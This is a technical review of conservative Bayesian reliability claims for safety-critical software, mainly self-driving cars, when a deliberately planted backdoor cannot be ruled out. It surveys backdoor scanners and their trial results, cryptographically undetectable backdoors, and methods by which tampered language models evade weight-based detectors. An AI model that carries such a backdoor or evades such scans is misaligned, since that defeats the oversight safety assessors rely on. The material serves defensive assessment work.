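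*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* applies this to three assessors of a nuclear protection system. Each has a complete prior for q with an average of 1 in 10,000, and they begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the pfd is no worse than that. Each also sets φ₁ and φ₂ at 5%. At first, their confidence grows almost as if they were certain the tests were independent. It later peaks and then declines towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens for any φ₂ above zero when, as here, the prior gives no probability to a pfd of exactly zero.

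Confidence does not decline if the system may be fault-free. In the nuclear example of *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 70% confident of fault-freeness and wants to claim a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. Confidence rises with every clean test towards the limit given earlier, which is 93.3% if φ₂ is 5%, unless φ₂ is 30% or more, in which case it stays at 70%.

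A much smaller doubt can greatly weaken a more ambitious claim. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is sure of independence and has an engineering goal of 1 in 100,000 can claim a pfd below about 1 in 21,000 with 99% confidence. Salako and Zhao report that with φ₂ at 0.35%, the best claim at the same confidence is 1 in 10. The change is abrupt because 99% confidence leaves only 1% probability for all explanations of the clean record other than a good system. Once φ₂ is large enough to raise their probability above 1%, the assessor has to weaken the claim until a system that violated it would have had a fair chance of failing the first test.

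### When a failure raises confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives a vehicle example in which the claim is a death rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, with the same goal (10⁻¹⁰) and floor (10⁻¹⁵) as before. Confidence in the claim eventually falls if nobody dies, but after a few deaths it can rise again towards certainty, so a fleet with some deaths can end up with a stronger claim than a fleet with none.

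The table below applies the paper's model with θ = 0.9, φ₂ = 1% and φ₁ = 0. These values are illustrative, and the results are not in the paper.

| Miles driven | Confidence after no deaths | Confidence after one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 97% | 14% |
| 50 billion | 38% | 81% |
| 100 billion | 0.4% | 94% |

After 50 billion miles without a death, the possibility that the car is bad with λ = 1 lowers confidence in the same way as the possibility that it was tampered with and never fails in testing. A single death with clean miles on either side rules out λ = 1. The worst remaining explanation is a bad car whose fatal miles come in bursts averaging about 250 miles. Such a car would hardly ever produce a burst of one mile, so the isolated death counts against it.

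These distances are far beyond what any fleet has driven on one version of its software. Below about 37 billion miles, a death still lowers confidence in this example. The result also depends heavily on the floor. If the assessor thinks a rate of 10⁻¹⁶ is possible, confidence after 50 billion miles and one death is 29% instead of 81%.

Salako and Zhao also find that deaths on consecutive miles require much more driving afterwards than isolated ones. If φ₂ is at least as large as θ, an isolated failure permanently reduces confidence to zero. They advise assessors to check their prior beliefs against these conditions before paying for a test.

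### Whether the Klotz model covers a planted fault

A system with λ = 1 resembles a system with a planted fault because it passes every test even though it does not meet the claim. The two doubts therefore limit confidence in a failure rate in the same way. After the test, however, a system with λ = 1 that passed its first demand will never fail, whereas a planted fault is dangerous because it causes failures later.

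If the claim concerns the next m demands instead of the failure rate, doubt about independence means the assessor needs only one more test demand. In the Klotz model, a system that has just succeeded survives the next m demands with probability (1 − v)^m, so v takes the place of q in ordinary CBI. The worst-case reliability derived by Strigini and Povyakalo therefore still holds, with n − 1 clean demands in place of n. For the same claim, a 1% probability of a planted fault can leave a risk of 1.1% after any amount of testing.

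The model does not account for a planted fault whose trigger cannot appear in testing, because it assumes that the failure probability is the same in testing and in use. Such a fault has a failure probability of zero in testing, so under the model that probability would also have to be zero in use.

The problem can still occur when every mile has the same probability of failure. Suppose one of 10,000 towns has a marked stop sign, and the car fails on every mile driven in that town. The developer tests the car for 10,000 miles in one town chosen at random, and customers then drive one mile in each of the 10,000 towns. Every mile, in the test or afterwards, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure. But the car has a 99.99% chance of passing the test and is certain to fail afterwards, because the test covers only one town and the customers drive in all of them.

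The Klotz model is protected by a stronger assumption called stationarity, which means that the whole pattern of failures, including how they cluster, is the same at all times. Stationarity alone limits how badly a clean record can mislead. Two consecutive periods of n demands have the same chance of being clean, so a clean period followed by one with a failure is as probable as the reverse. These two outcomes cannot both happen, so neither can have a probability above one half.

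A fault that causes a failure on every 20,000th demand, with an unknown starting point, reaches this limit. It passes a test of 10,000 demands half the time and then always fails within the next 10,000. If the assessor states only P and allows any stationary pattern, the worst-case reliability for m = n is

2P / (1 + P),

compared with 2√P/(1 + √P) for independent demands. For P = 0.9 these are 94.7% and 97.4%. More testing continues to help. If the test is 100 times as long as the future period, the same argument applied to 101 consecutive periods limits the risk to 0.11%. These bounds are derived here and do not come from Salako and Zhao's papers.

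A planted fault breaks stationarity because someone can wait until after the test to present the trigger. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the Klotz model cannot express changes over time, such as software updates that accidentally add faults. For systems that change in this way, they recommend claims about future failure-free operation, since a single pfd no longer describes the system.

### Carrying a record over to a new version or setting

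The standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for the same software in the same conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this wastes information, because small changes rarely ruin a system. Like Zhao and colleagues, they instead use a probability φ that the system is no worse after the change. Evidence for φ could be that developers removed known bugs or added an independent safety monitor.

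The belief supports less than one might expect. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an old system whose pfd is known to be exactly q_A and a new one that nobody has tested. In the worst case, the chance that the new system fails on its first demand is

1 − φ(1 − q_A).

With q_A at 1 in 10,000 and φ at 99%, this is about 1 in 100. Even if φ is 100%, the assessor can claim only that the new system is as good as the old one.

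Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of using beliefs about the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one. This is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system's pfd is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, with equal odds. After 5,000 clean tests of the new system, the shortcut gives a chance of failure on the next demand of about 1 in 59,000. But if the improvement reduced the worse value to 1 in 2,500 and left the other unchanged, the correct figure is about 1 in 17,000. The figure is higher because a system with a pfd of 1 in 2,500 is more likely to pass the tests than one with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, so passing them is weaker evidence that the system is not the worse one.

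Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a car that drove in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count short traffic scenarios instead of miles. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, so they set φ at 0.9. For each season, the assessor has confidence θ = 0.8 that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

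After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% if the car has no winter record. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well, it rises to about 89.9% and then levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as roughly 120 more summer ones would. The proof is omitted, however, and the formulas that Salako and colleagues published for the same beliefs give 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it. The winter record may therefore add less confidence than the example suggests.

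In either case, the benefit levels off because no number of winter scenarios can remove the 10% doubt about the comparison between the seasons. For a planted fault, that doubt matters most. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support φ with statistics on weather, light and traffic, which are useful for predicting accidental failures but contain no information about whether someone will put a sticker on a stop sign in June.

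Stress testing has the same weakness. Salako and colleagues show that the failure probability in use is no higher than in testing if testers give the difficult kinds of demand more weight than real use does and keep the mix within each kind the same as in real use. A test with thousands of stop signs in heavy rain meets the first condition, but it violates the second if none of the test signs has the sticker and some signs on real roads will.

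As with the new version of the car discussed earlier, a very long record in the old setting can reduce confidence in the car in the new setting. In one example from Salako and colleagues, φ is 0.95, θ is 0.9, and the claim is a death rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per mile in a second city where the car has not yet driven. Their formula gives the highest confidence, 94%, after about 460 million clean miles in the first city, but only 10% after 50 billion. The fall comes from the belief that a car which is extremely good in the first city is just inadequate in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject that belief, but nothing the assessor stated rules it out.

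A planted fault makes the combination realistic, since tampering with an update can make the new version dangerous even when the old one has a spotless record. The correlation remains unrealistic because a saboteur's decision need not depend on how good the old version was. An assessor willing to assume this independence can add the belief that φ is the same whatever the quality of the old version. The old version's clean record then leaves φ unchanged, and confidence in the car no longer falls to 10%. That confidence still cannot exceed φ until the new version has its own record, which has the same limits as any other test against a planted fault.

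### Staged deployment

Operators seldom wait for a complete demonstration of safety. They put a few vehicles on the road, watch them closely and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this practice into a method that keeps the risk acceptable at each stage and uses the growing record of safe operation to justify the next. At every stage, CBI gives a lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over a limited future period. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable because any claim of very high safety has a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

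Strigini (2025) illustrates the size of this problem in workshop slides. Suppose an analysis shows a 1 in 10 million probability of a mishap per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Safe operation under strict monitoring reduces that chance, and so reduces the overall probability.

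The CBI formula for a possibly fault-free system shows how such a rollout could proceed. Suppose P is 0.9, the other 10% is on accidental faults, and the operator accepts a 1% risk of a failure in each stage. Each stage can then add about 29% to the distance the fleet has already driven without a failure, so growing from one million miles to one billion takes about 27 stages. If the software has a fault, it will probably either cause a failure while the fleet is still small or cause failures so rarely that they are tolerable for a while in a larger fleet.

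This reasoning fails if the planted fault stays dormant during the rollout. The fault could be set to activate on a later date, or its author could hold back the trigger until every customer has the car. The early stages would then show no sign of the fault, regardless of their number and size.

Suppose the assessor moves one percentage point of the 10% from accidental faults to a planted one. If the trigger might appear in any stage, each stage carries a risk of at least 1.1%, so the 1% limit rules out every stage, even one of a single mile. If the assessor argues that an attacker would wait for the full fleet, the early stages become acceptable again, but the final stage still carries a risk of at least 1.1%. Growing the fleet more slowly would reduce that risk only if the trigger can also appear by chance.

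A planted fault can also stay dormant until the fleet is large enough for it to do the most harm. In a pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, an accidental fault that causes one crash per million miles would cause its first crash after about 100 days on average, and the operator could then stop the fleet. A planted fault that waits for a fleet of 10,000 cars can cause thousands of crashes on the first day. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that deploying self-driving cars despite uncertainty about their safety might be tolerable if feedback after deployment reliably reduces that uncertainty. A planted fault violates this condition because the feedback is reassuring until the fault triggers.

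### A whole fleet failing at once

All the cars in a fleet run the same software and have the same faults. If they still fail independently, it is because they meet different circumstances. For example, two cars in different towns rarely face the same glare at the same moment.

Suppose each of 10,000 vehicles fails with a probability of one in a million per day, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 0.01 per day. Now suppose instead that the vehicles have only one fault, which makes all of them fail together on one day in a million. The expected number is again 0.01 per day, but little else is the same:

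| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten or more on a given day | About 3 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a million |
| Chance of 1,000 days without a failure | 0.005% | 99.9% |

A claim about the average failure rate per vehicle cannot distinguish between these fleets, even though emergency services can deal with a crash every hundred days but not with 10,000 in one morning.

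A clean record also provides less evidence about a shared fault than about independent failures. If failures are independent, 1,000 clean days with 10,000 vehicles provide ten million vehicle-days of evidence, but for a shared fault they provide only 1,000 days. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover the 69 million miles in the earlier CBI example in 69 days. This would provide only 69 days of evidence about a trigger that reaches every car at the same time, such as a date or a false satellite signal. Showing with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, regardless of fleet size.

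Many triggers lie between these extremes. A sticker on one sign affects only the cars that pass it, while the same sticker on signs in fifty cities affects many cars, but not all, on the same day. Within a single system, a common trigger can likewise defeat both redundant channels.

Copies can fail together even without an attacker, because they share whatever the assessor is unsure about. In Strigini's example, 1,000 missions have a 90% chance of practically no mishaps and a 10% chance of about ten. The average probability of a mishap is 1 in 1,000 per mission, but if missions were independent at that rate, all 1,000 would go well only 37% of the time. The ten mishaps would be spread over the 1,000 missions, so an operator who stopped after the first would avoid most of them. A trigger that reached every vehicle at once, however, would make the whole fleet fail before anyone could react.

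## How likely a planted fault is, and what evidence can change that

Clean tests cannot lower π, the probability of a planted fault, if the trigger never appears in them. The assessor has to justify a value of π below the threshold for the claim in some other way. A starting value might come from counts of malicious models or from a judgement about who could have tampered with the system. Inspecting the model can then lower that value.

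### Counts of malicious models

Developers often build on a model that a stranger has trained and uploaded to a public site such as Hugging Face. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three such sites between March and May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate there of about 1 in 2,600. An earlier survey of Hugging Face, *Models Are Codes* (2024), found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%.

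The highest of these rates is about a hundred times the lowest, mainly because the surveys counted different things. Ali and Case counted a model only if it did something harmful when they ran it. One of the 41 gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times before anyone noticed. Protect AI's figure also includes models that only looked suspicious. For the car, with θ = 0.9, a claim at 99% confidence would still be possible if π were 1 in 2,600, but not if it were 1.3%.

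The two research surveys looked for harmful code that runs when someone loads or uses the model. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) similarly defines a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations such as opening a network connection or executing commands. If a network misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, the fault lies in its weights (the numbers it learned) rather than in such code, so these surveys would have counted the network as harmless.

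The surveys also leave out whatever their tools missed. Ali and Case gave their 41 malicious models to four existing scanners, which found between 29% and 93% of them. A survey with the weakest scanner would have reported 12 malicious models instead of 41. Nobody knows how many malicious models Ali and Case missed. They ran the models on artificial inputs, such as random images, and acknowledge that malicious code may respond only to specific inputs. Their survey could therefore have missed such code, just as a failure-free test can miss a planted fault.

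### Why a frequency may not fit a particular product

Even a complete count would give only an average rate, and attackers do not choose their targets at random. Suppose attackers have sabotaged 10 of 10,000 products, an average rate of 0.1%. If they targeted only the 50 products that control vehicles, the rate among those is 20%. An assessor of driving software who used the average would set π 200 times too low.

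A manufacturer's history is also weak evidence about planted faults. Zhao and colleagues showed how fifty earlier products with clean records can be strong evidence against accidental faults. But the records would look the same if all fifty products contained planted faults whose triggers nobody had used, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the history does not change π.

Attackers may also know how the assessor decides what to accept. Ali and Case assume that an attacker tests a malicious model on the public scanners and uploads it only if it passes. Attackers can also exploit rules about whom to inspect. If a company inspects models from unknown suppliers but accepts those from a trusted supplier without inspection, an attacker has a reason to bribe someone at the trusted supplier. The low π that justified the exemption may then be too low.

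### An upper limit instead of an estimate

An assessor could refuse to assign any probability to a deliberate act, because a saboteur can read the assessment and react to it, unlike the process that a failure rate describes. A figure such as 1% may also look like a measurement when it is a guess.

These are good reasons not to treat π as a frequency, but in CBI π is a degree of belief, and an upper limit on it is enough. It is easier to defend the claim that π is at most 2% than the claim that it is 2%. Refusing to give any number also affects the result, because the worst case then assigns all of 1 − P to planted faults.

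The assessor can also work backwards from the claim. For the car, 95% confidence requires π to be below 4.7%, so the question is whether the assessor would accept odds of 20 to 1 that the network contains no planted fault. This may be easier to discuss than an open question about the intentions of unknown people.

Dividing the limit among those who could have planted the fault can help. Suppose the assessor allows 0.3% for the company that supplied the training images, 0.2% for the contractor that trained the network and 0.1% for the manufacturer's own staff. The chance that at least one of them planted a fault is then at most 0.6%, even if they might have acted together. The sum is an upper limit only if the list is complete, so the assessor should add an allowance for routes that nobody thought of.

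The limit has to include doubts about the reasoning behind it. An assessor may have an argument that π is at most 1% but be only 90% sure that the argument is sound. If nothing limits π when the argument is wrong, the overall value could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%,

which rules out the 95% claim for the car. If the assessor can defend a fallback limit of 20% for that case, the overall value is at most 2.9% and the claim remains possible. A rough second argument can therefore be worth more than further work on the first.

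### What a clean scan is worth

A scan is a procedure that examines a model for signs of a planted fault and either raises an alarm or does not. Its miss rate is the share of models with a planted fault for which it raises no alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the share of models without one for which it does. After a scan without an alarm,

new odds of a planted fault = old odds × (miss rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

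The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. Suppose π is 1%, and a scan detects 90% of planted faults with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 100,000 networks, 1,000 would have a planted fault. The scan would pass 100 of these and 94,050 of the 99,000 others. A network that passes therefore has a planted fault with probability 100/94,150, or about 0.11%.

With θ = 0.9 and π = 1%, no amount of driving alone could support a claim about the car at 99% confidence. Adding the scan result to the model derived earlier makes the claim possible after about 224 million miles without a death.

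The calculation changes if the scan can never find some kinds of planted fault. Suppose a fifth of planted faults are undetectable and the scan detects 90% of the rest. It then passes 200 + 80 = 280 of the 1,000 networks with a planted fault, so π falls only to about 0.30%. Supporting the 99% claim for the car then requires about 250 million miles. Even if the scan detected every fault in the other four fifths, π would still be 0.21%.

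In the same 100,000 networks, the scan raises 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so a network that triggers an alarm has only a 15% probability of containing a planted fault. A developer may be tempted to adjust the settings and scan again until the alarm goes away. But an unrepaired system that can retake a test will eventually pass it, so the final result is no longer the clean scan that the formula describes.

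### Why repeated scans add so little

Repeated scans usually do not miss planted faults independently. A scan misses a fault because of something about the fault, such as an unusual kind of trigger, which stays the same when someone repeats the scan. If the misses were independent, each clean scan would cut the odds of a planted fault roughly tenfold.

The following table starts from π = 1%. It assumes that each scan detects 90% of the faults it can find and that the whole series of scans has a 5% false-alarm rate.

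| Clean scans | All misses independent | A fifth of faults always escape, other misses independent | Each scan misses the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Scans that work in different ways are more useful together. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested two kinds of detector on adapters, small add-on files that change a language model's behaviour. One tried a set of phrases on the model and looked for odd responses. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it found 83–87% of the tampered adapters without a false alarm. The other examined only the adapter's weights and caught every tampered adapter that the first had missed.

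This does not make the two detectors independent. The trial included no attacker trying to evade both. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, even though nobody was trying to make them fail.

### Proofs that some planted faults cannot be found

Cryptographers have shown how to plant faults that no practical scan can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan-approval program. The program does well on the bank's test cases, but the contractor can sell customers a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

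One of their methods works on any model. The contractor adds a check that changes the output when certain details of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest of it. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. An inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the altered model behaves differently. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs cannot use them to make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this guarantee relatively weak because it does not cover an inspector who can look inside the model.

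Their stronger result does cover such an inspector. The contractor uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers that start the process with chosen ones that only look random. An inspector who sees the finished model, all the training data and even those numbers still cannot tell them from random ones in any reasonable amount of time.

This stronger proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not cover the deep network that finds pedestrians. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites two later extensions, one for common image networks and one for a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power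 would not reveal the fault.

According to Khilar, all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add altered examples to the training data may have far less freedom. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an inspector with access to the weights can reconstruct any hidden trigger that a model can learn from examples. If Kaneko is right, a dishonest contractor threatens the value of a scan more than a dishonest supplier of images does.

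For a fault planted by the stronger method, every efficient scan raises an alarm about as often as it would on an untampered model. The Bayes factor is then 1, so a clean scan does not change the odds of such a fault. If an assessor assigns a fifth of π to these faults, a clean result from an efficient scan can therefore reduce the overall odds of a planted fault at most fivefold.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, derived a different limit on detection without using cryptography. They asked whether one detector could work against every possible attacker. In their model, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the training data, and the detector has to determine whether that happened. They gave the detector the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more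 than a real inspector would have.

If there are infinitely many possible data points, every universal detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the proof gives a minimum size for the training set. There are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a universal detector for them would typically need more than 10^900 training images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest datasets, such as short tables with a few categories.

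The result assumes that the attacker's data can overlap slightly with clean data. Detection is possible if the two can never overlap, or if the detector is built with knowledge of how the attacker alters the data and the alterations are large or numerous enough. The proof therefore shows that every successful scan relies on some assumption about the attacker, not that scans fail in practice. An assessor who uses a scan has to defend its assumption.

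Pichler and colleagues also criticise almost all of the studies they examined for testing defences only on tampered models, without reporting how often the defences raised an alarm on clean ones. A detection rate of 90% means little without that figure. A scan that flagged 90% of all models at random would achieve it too, and its Bayes factor would be 0.1/0.1, or 1.

### How well scans work in trials

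The largest set of trials comes from TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Research teams sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on clean and tampered models that the teams had never seen. The trials covered image recognition, language, game-playing and computer security.

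Two approaches worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a planted fault, and it was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

One trigger-inversion detector, ODSCAN, looks for faults in networks that locate objects in an image, a task close to finding pedestrians. On 594 such networks, 290 of them tampered with in six different ways, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task. Accuracy alone does not give the miss rate. If that average is the share of all 594 networks classified correctly, ODSCAN made about 36 mistakes. A clean scan would then reduce π from 1% to about 0.13% if all 36 were missed faults, or to practically zero if all were false alarms.

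BAIT, a detector for language models, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. An attacker may train a model to produce a fixed sentence whenever the trigger appears. Such a model tends to complete the sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as a possible first word. In a trial with 125 models, it gave a tampered model a higher score than a clean one about 98% of the time.

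BAIT's developers prepared 113 of those 125 models, although BAIT also got a perfect score in a separate TrojAI trial. A more basic limitation is that BAIT searches for a fixed output, while a model that writes insecure code when triggered can do so in countless ways. The Microsoft scanner that Matsuoka describes had a similar limitation. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

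An inspector can sometimes find evidence of a planted fault without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method's top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the planted behaviour, so ordinary tests with those phrases would have shown nothing, but the phrases would show an inspector where to look.

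### Clean models that look tampered with

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Networks can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". ODSCAN's developers found that a suitable patch could fool an ordinary object-detection network more than half the time. Their reconstructions of genuine triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone could not reliably distinguish planted Trojans from natural ones.

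Whether such an alarm is false depends on what π covers. If π covers only deliberate sabotage, an alarm about a natural weakness is false. But an attacker who finds that weakness after release can use it just as they would a planted trigger, as the earlier adversarial input case showed. The assessor could therefore extend π to cover any hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit. Some false alarms would then become correct, but π would have to start higher, because natural weaknesses are much more common than sabotage.

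### When conditions change

A detector that works well in one setting may fail in another. Lelle's weight detector separated tampered and clean adapters perfectly on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a related model with 7 billion, it ranked a tampered adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its alarm threshold also had to be adjusted for adapter size. A threshold set for one size missed every tampered adapter among smaller ones and raised an alarm for every clean adapter among larger ones. The detector that tried out phrases needed no such adjustment.

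Reese and colleagues report similar problems across TrojAI. Detectors fitted the details of a particular trial too closely, and methods developed for images needed a lot of work before they could handle language. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the largest systems now in use.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tried to build a more general scanner for image classifiers. They argue that earlier scanners were too specialised, and that many fail if the attacker also trains the network to resist small changes to its input. Across a range of attacks, their scanner was right 79.4% of the time without any of the original training data and 90.7% of the time with a small clean sample of it. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a clean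 scan reduces π from 1% to about 0.26% without the sample and 0.10% with it. A more general scanner may therefore provide weaker evidence per scan.

A scan loses the most detection power when the attacker knows how it works. Khilar developed a method that reads part of the trigger phrase directly from a language model's weights. It found a trigger word in all 14 ordinary tampered models, and a version of its score, corrected for differences in training, raised no alarm on six clean models. Khilar then tested two ways an attacker could evade the method. When the part of the model that the method reads was left untrained and filled with other numbers, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. When the model was trained to keep the score itself low, the method succeeded in 0 of 2 cases at every strength tried, and the planted behaviour still worked every time.

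A miss rate measured on ordinary tampered models therefore applies only to attackers who do not adapt. The earlier calculation assumed that a fifth of faults always escape the scan, which could represent a 20% chance that the attacker knew the scan and planned around it. If that chance is 50%, a clean scan reduces π only from 1% to 0.58%. An assessor who keeps some scanning methods secret can justify assuming a lower chance, but then outsiders cannot check how well those methods work.

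### How much a trial shows about a scan

A scan's miss rate is estimated from a limited trial. Suppose a scan detects all 50 tampered models in a trial. The zero-failure formula then gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5.8% on the miss rate, because a scan that misses 5.8% of tampered models would still detect all 50 about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The same formula gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate when the scan flags none of the clean models tested.

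The next table applies this to two of the published trials and one invented trial. The limits for Microsoft's misses use the corresponding formula for trials with misses. Each limit holds at 95% confidence on its own, and the last column assumes both rates are at their limits.

| Trial | Tampered models missed | Upper limit on miss rate | Clean models flagged | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | π after a clean scan, starting from 1% |
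|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Matsuoka) | 5 of 41 | 24% | 0 of 13 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 0 of 14 | 19% | 0 of 6 | 39% | 0.32% |
| Invented larger trial | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 0.06% |

Khilar's perfect score supports no stronger conclusion than Microsoft's 36 out of 41, because the trial was so much smaller.

Even these limits are too generous for CBI, which has to allow for the remaining 5% of doubt. An assessor who is 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 5.8%, and says nothing about the other 5%, must allow for an average miss rate of up to

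0.95 × 5.8% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 10.5%.

A perfect result on 50 models thus supports roughly the 90% detection rate in the first example.

The formula also treats the 50 models as independent samples of what an attacker might do. But they may be only five designs, each copied ten times with different random starting numbers. In that case, the trial provides five successes rather than fifty as evidence about a sixth design, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. This higher limit still assumes that the attacker picks a design the way the researchers did, whereas an attacker who has read their paper will look for one they did not try.

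### Updates and monitoring in use

A clean scan applies only to the version the inspector examined. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators often receive new versions, add-ons and settings after an audit, and that repeating the audit each time is expensive. Suppose a car's software is updated every month, and each update has a 1% chance of containing a new planted fault. Each update also passes a scan that detects 90% of planted faults and raises false alarms on 5% of fault-free versions. The chance that at least one of the year's twelve versions contained a planted fault is then about 1.3%, more than the 1% the assessor allowed for a single version before scanning it.

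Wen and colleagues propose monitoring the model while it is in use. Many services speed up a large language model by using a small one to predict its next words, which the large one then accepts or rejects. If the small model doesn't have the planted fault, it will not predict the planted behaviour, so a sudden rise in rejected predictions can reveal that someone has presented the trigger. Matsuoka mentions another approach, which uses simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, the classifiers distinguished these moments from normal operation more than 99% of the time.

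A monitor of this kind does not lower π. If nobody presents the trigger, it raises no alarm whether or not the model contains a planted fault, so a year without an alarm is no better evidence against a planted fault than a year without a failure. The monitor can limit the damage once an attack begins if the system can switch to something safe in time. A chatbot can withhold a suspicious answer, but a car that has just misread a stop sign may have only a second or two to react.

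## Claims that remain defensible

A developer who cannot rule out a planted fault can still make a precise two-part claim about the car. The first part is that, if the car has no planted fault, its rate of fatal failures is at most p, with confidence c. The second is an upper limit on π, the probability of a planted fault, together with the reasons for that limit. Road testing supports the first part, and scans of the model and checks on its suppliers support the second.

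### Combining the two parts

Suppose the conditional confidence is 95% and the probability of a planted fault, after all the evidence, is 1%. The probability that the car has no planted fault and also meets the target is

0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, or about 94%.

This multiplication does not require the two doubts to be independent, because the 95% already assumes there is no planted fault. If it is unclear whether the 95% assumes this, the assessor can add the doubts instead. The total doubt is then at most 6% (5% plus 1%), which leaves at least 94% confidence however the doubts are related.

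The 1% has to be the posterior probability. In the earlier example, the assessor starts with a 90% probability that the car meets the goal and has no planted fault, 9% that it misses the goal and has no planted fault, and 1% that it has a planted fault. The assessor reaches 95% conditional confidence after about 59 million miles without a death. By that point the clean record has raised π to 1.05%, and the combined confidence is 94.0%.

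Keeping the parts separate makes the claim easier to revise. If the assessor learns that attackers broke into the contractor that trained the network, the assessor might raise π to 20%. The combined confidence then falls to 76%, but the road test is still valid, so nobody has to repeat it. A regulator who distrusts the developer's limit on π can substitute another.

All this is lost if the developer reports only 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, because that sets π to zero without telling the reader. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, note that a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption, and nobody is responsible for checking an unstated assumption. Omitting π can also mislead a buyer who compares two cars. If one has 99% conditional confidence and a π of 5%, and the other has 96% and a π of 0.5%, the first looks better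 on conditional confidence alone. But its combined figure is 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the second.

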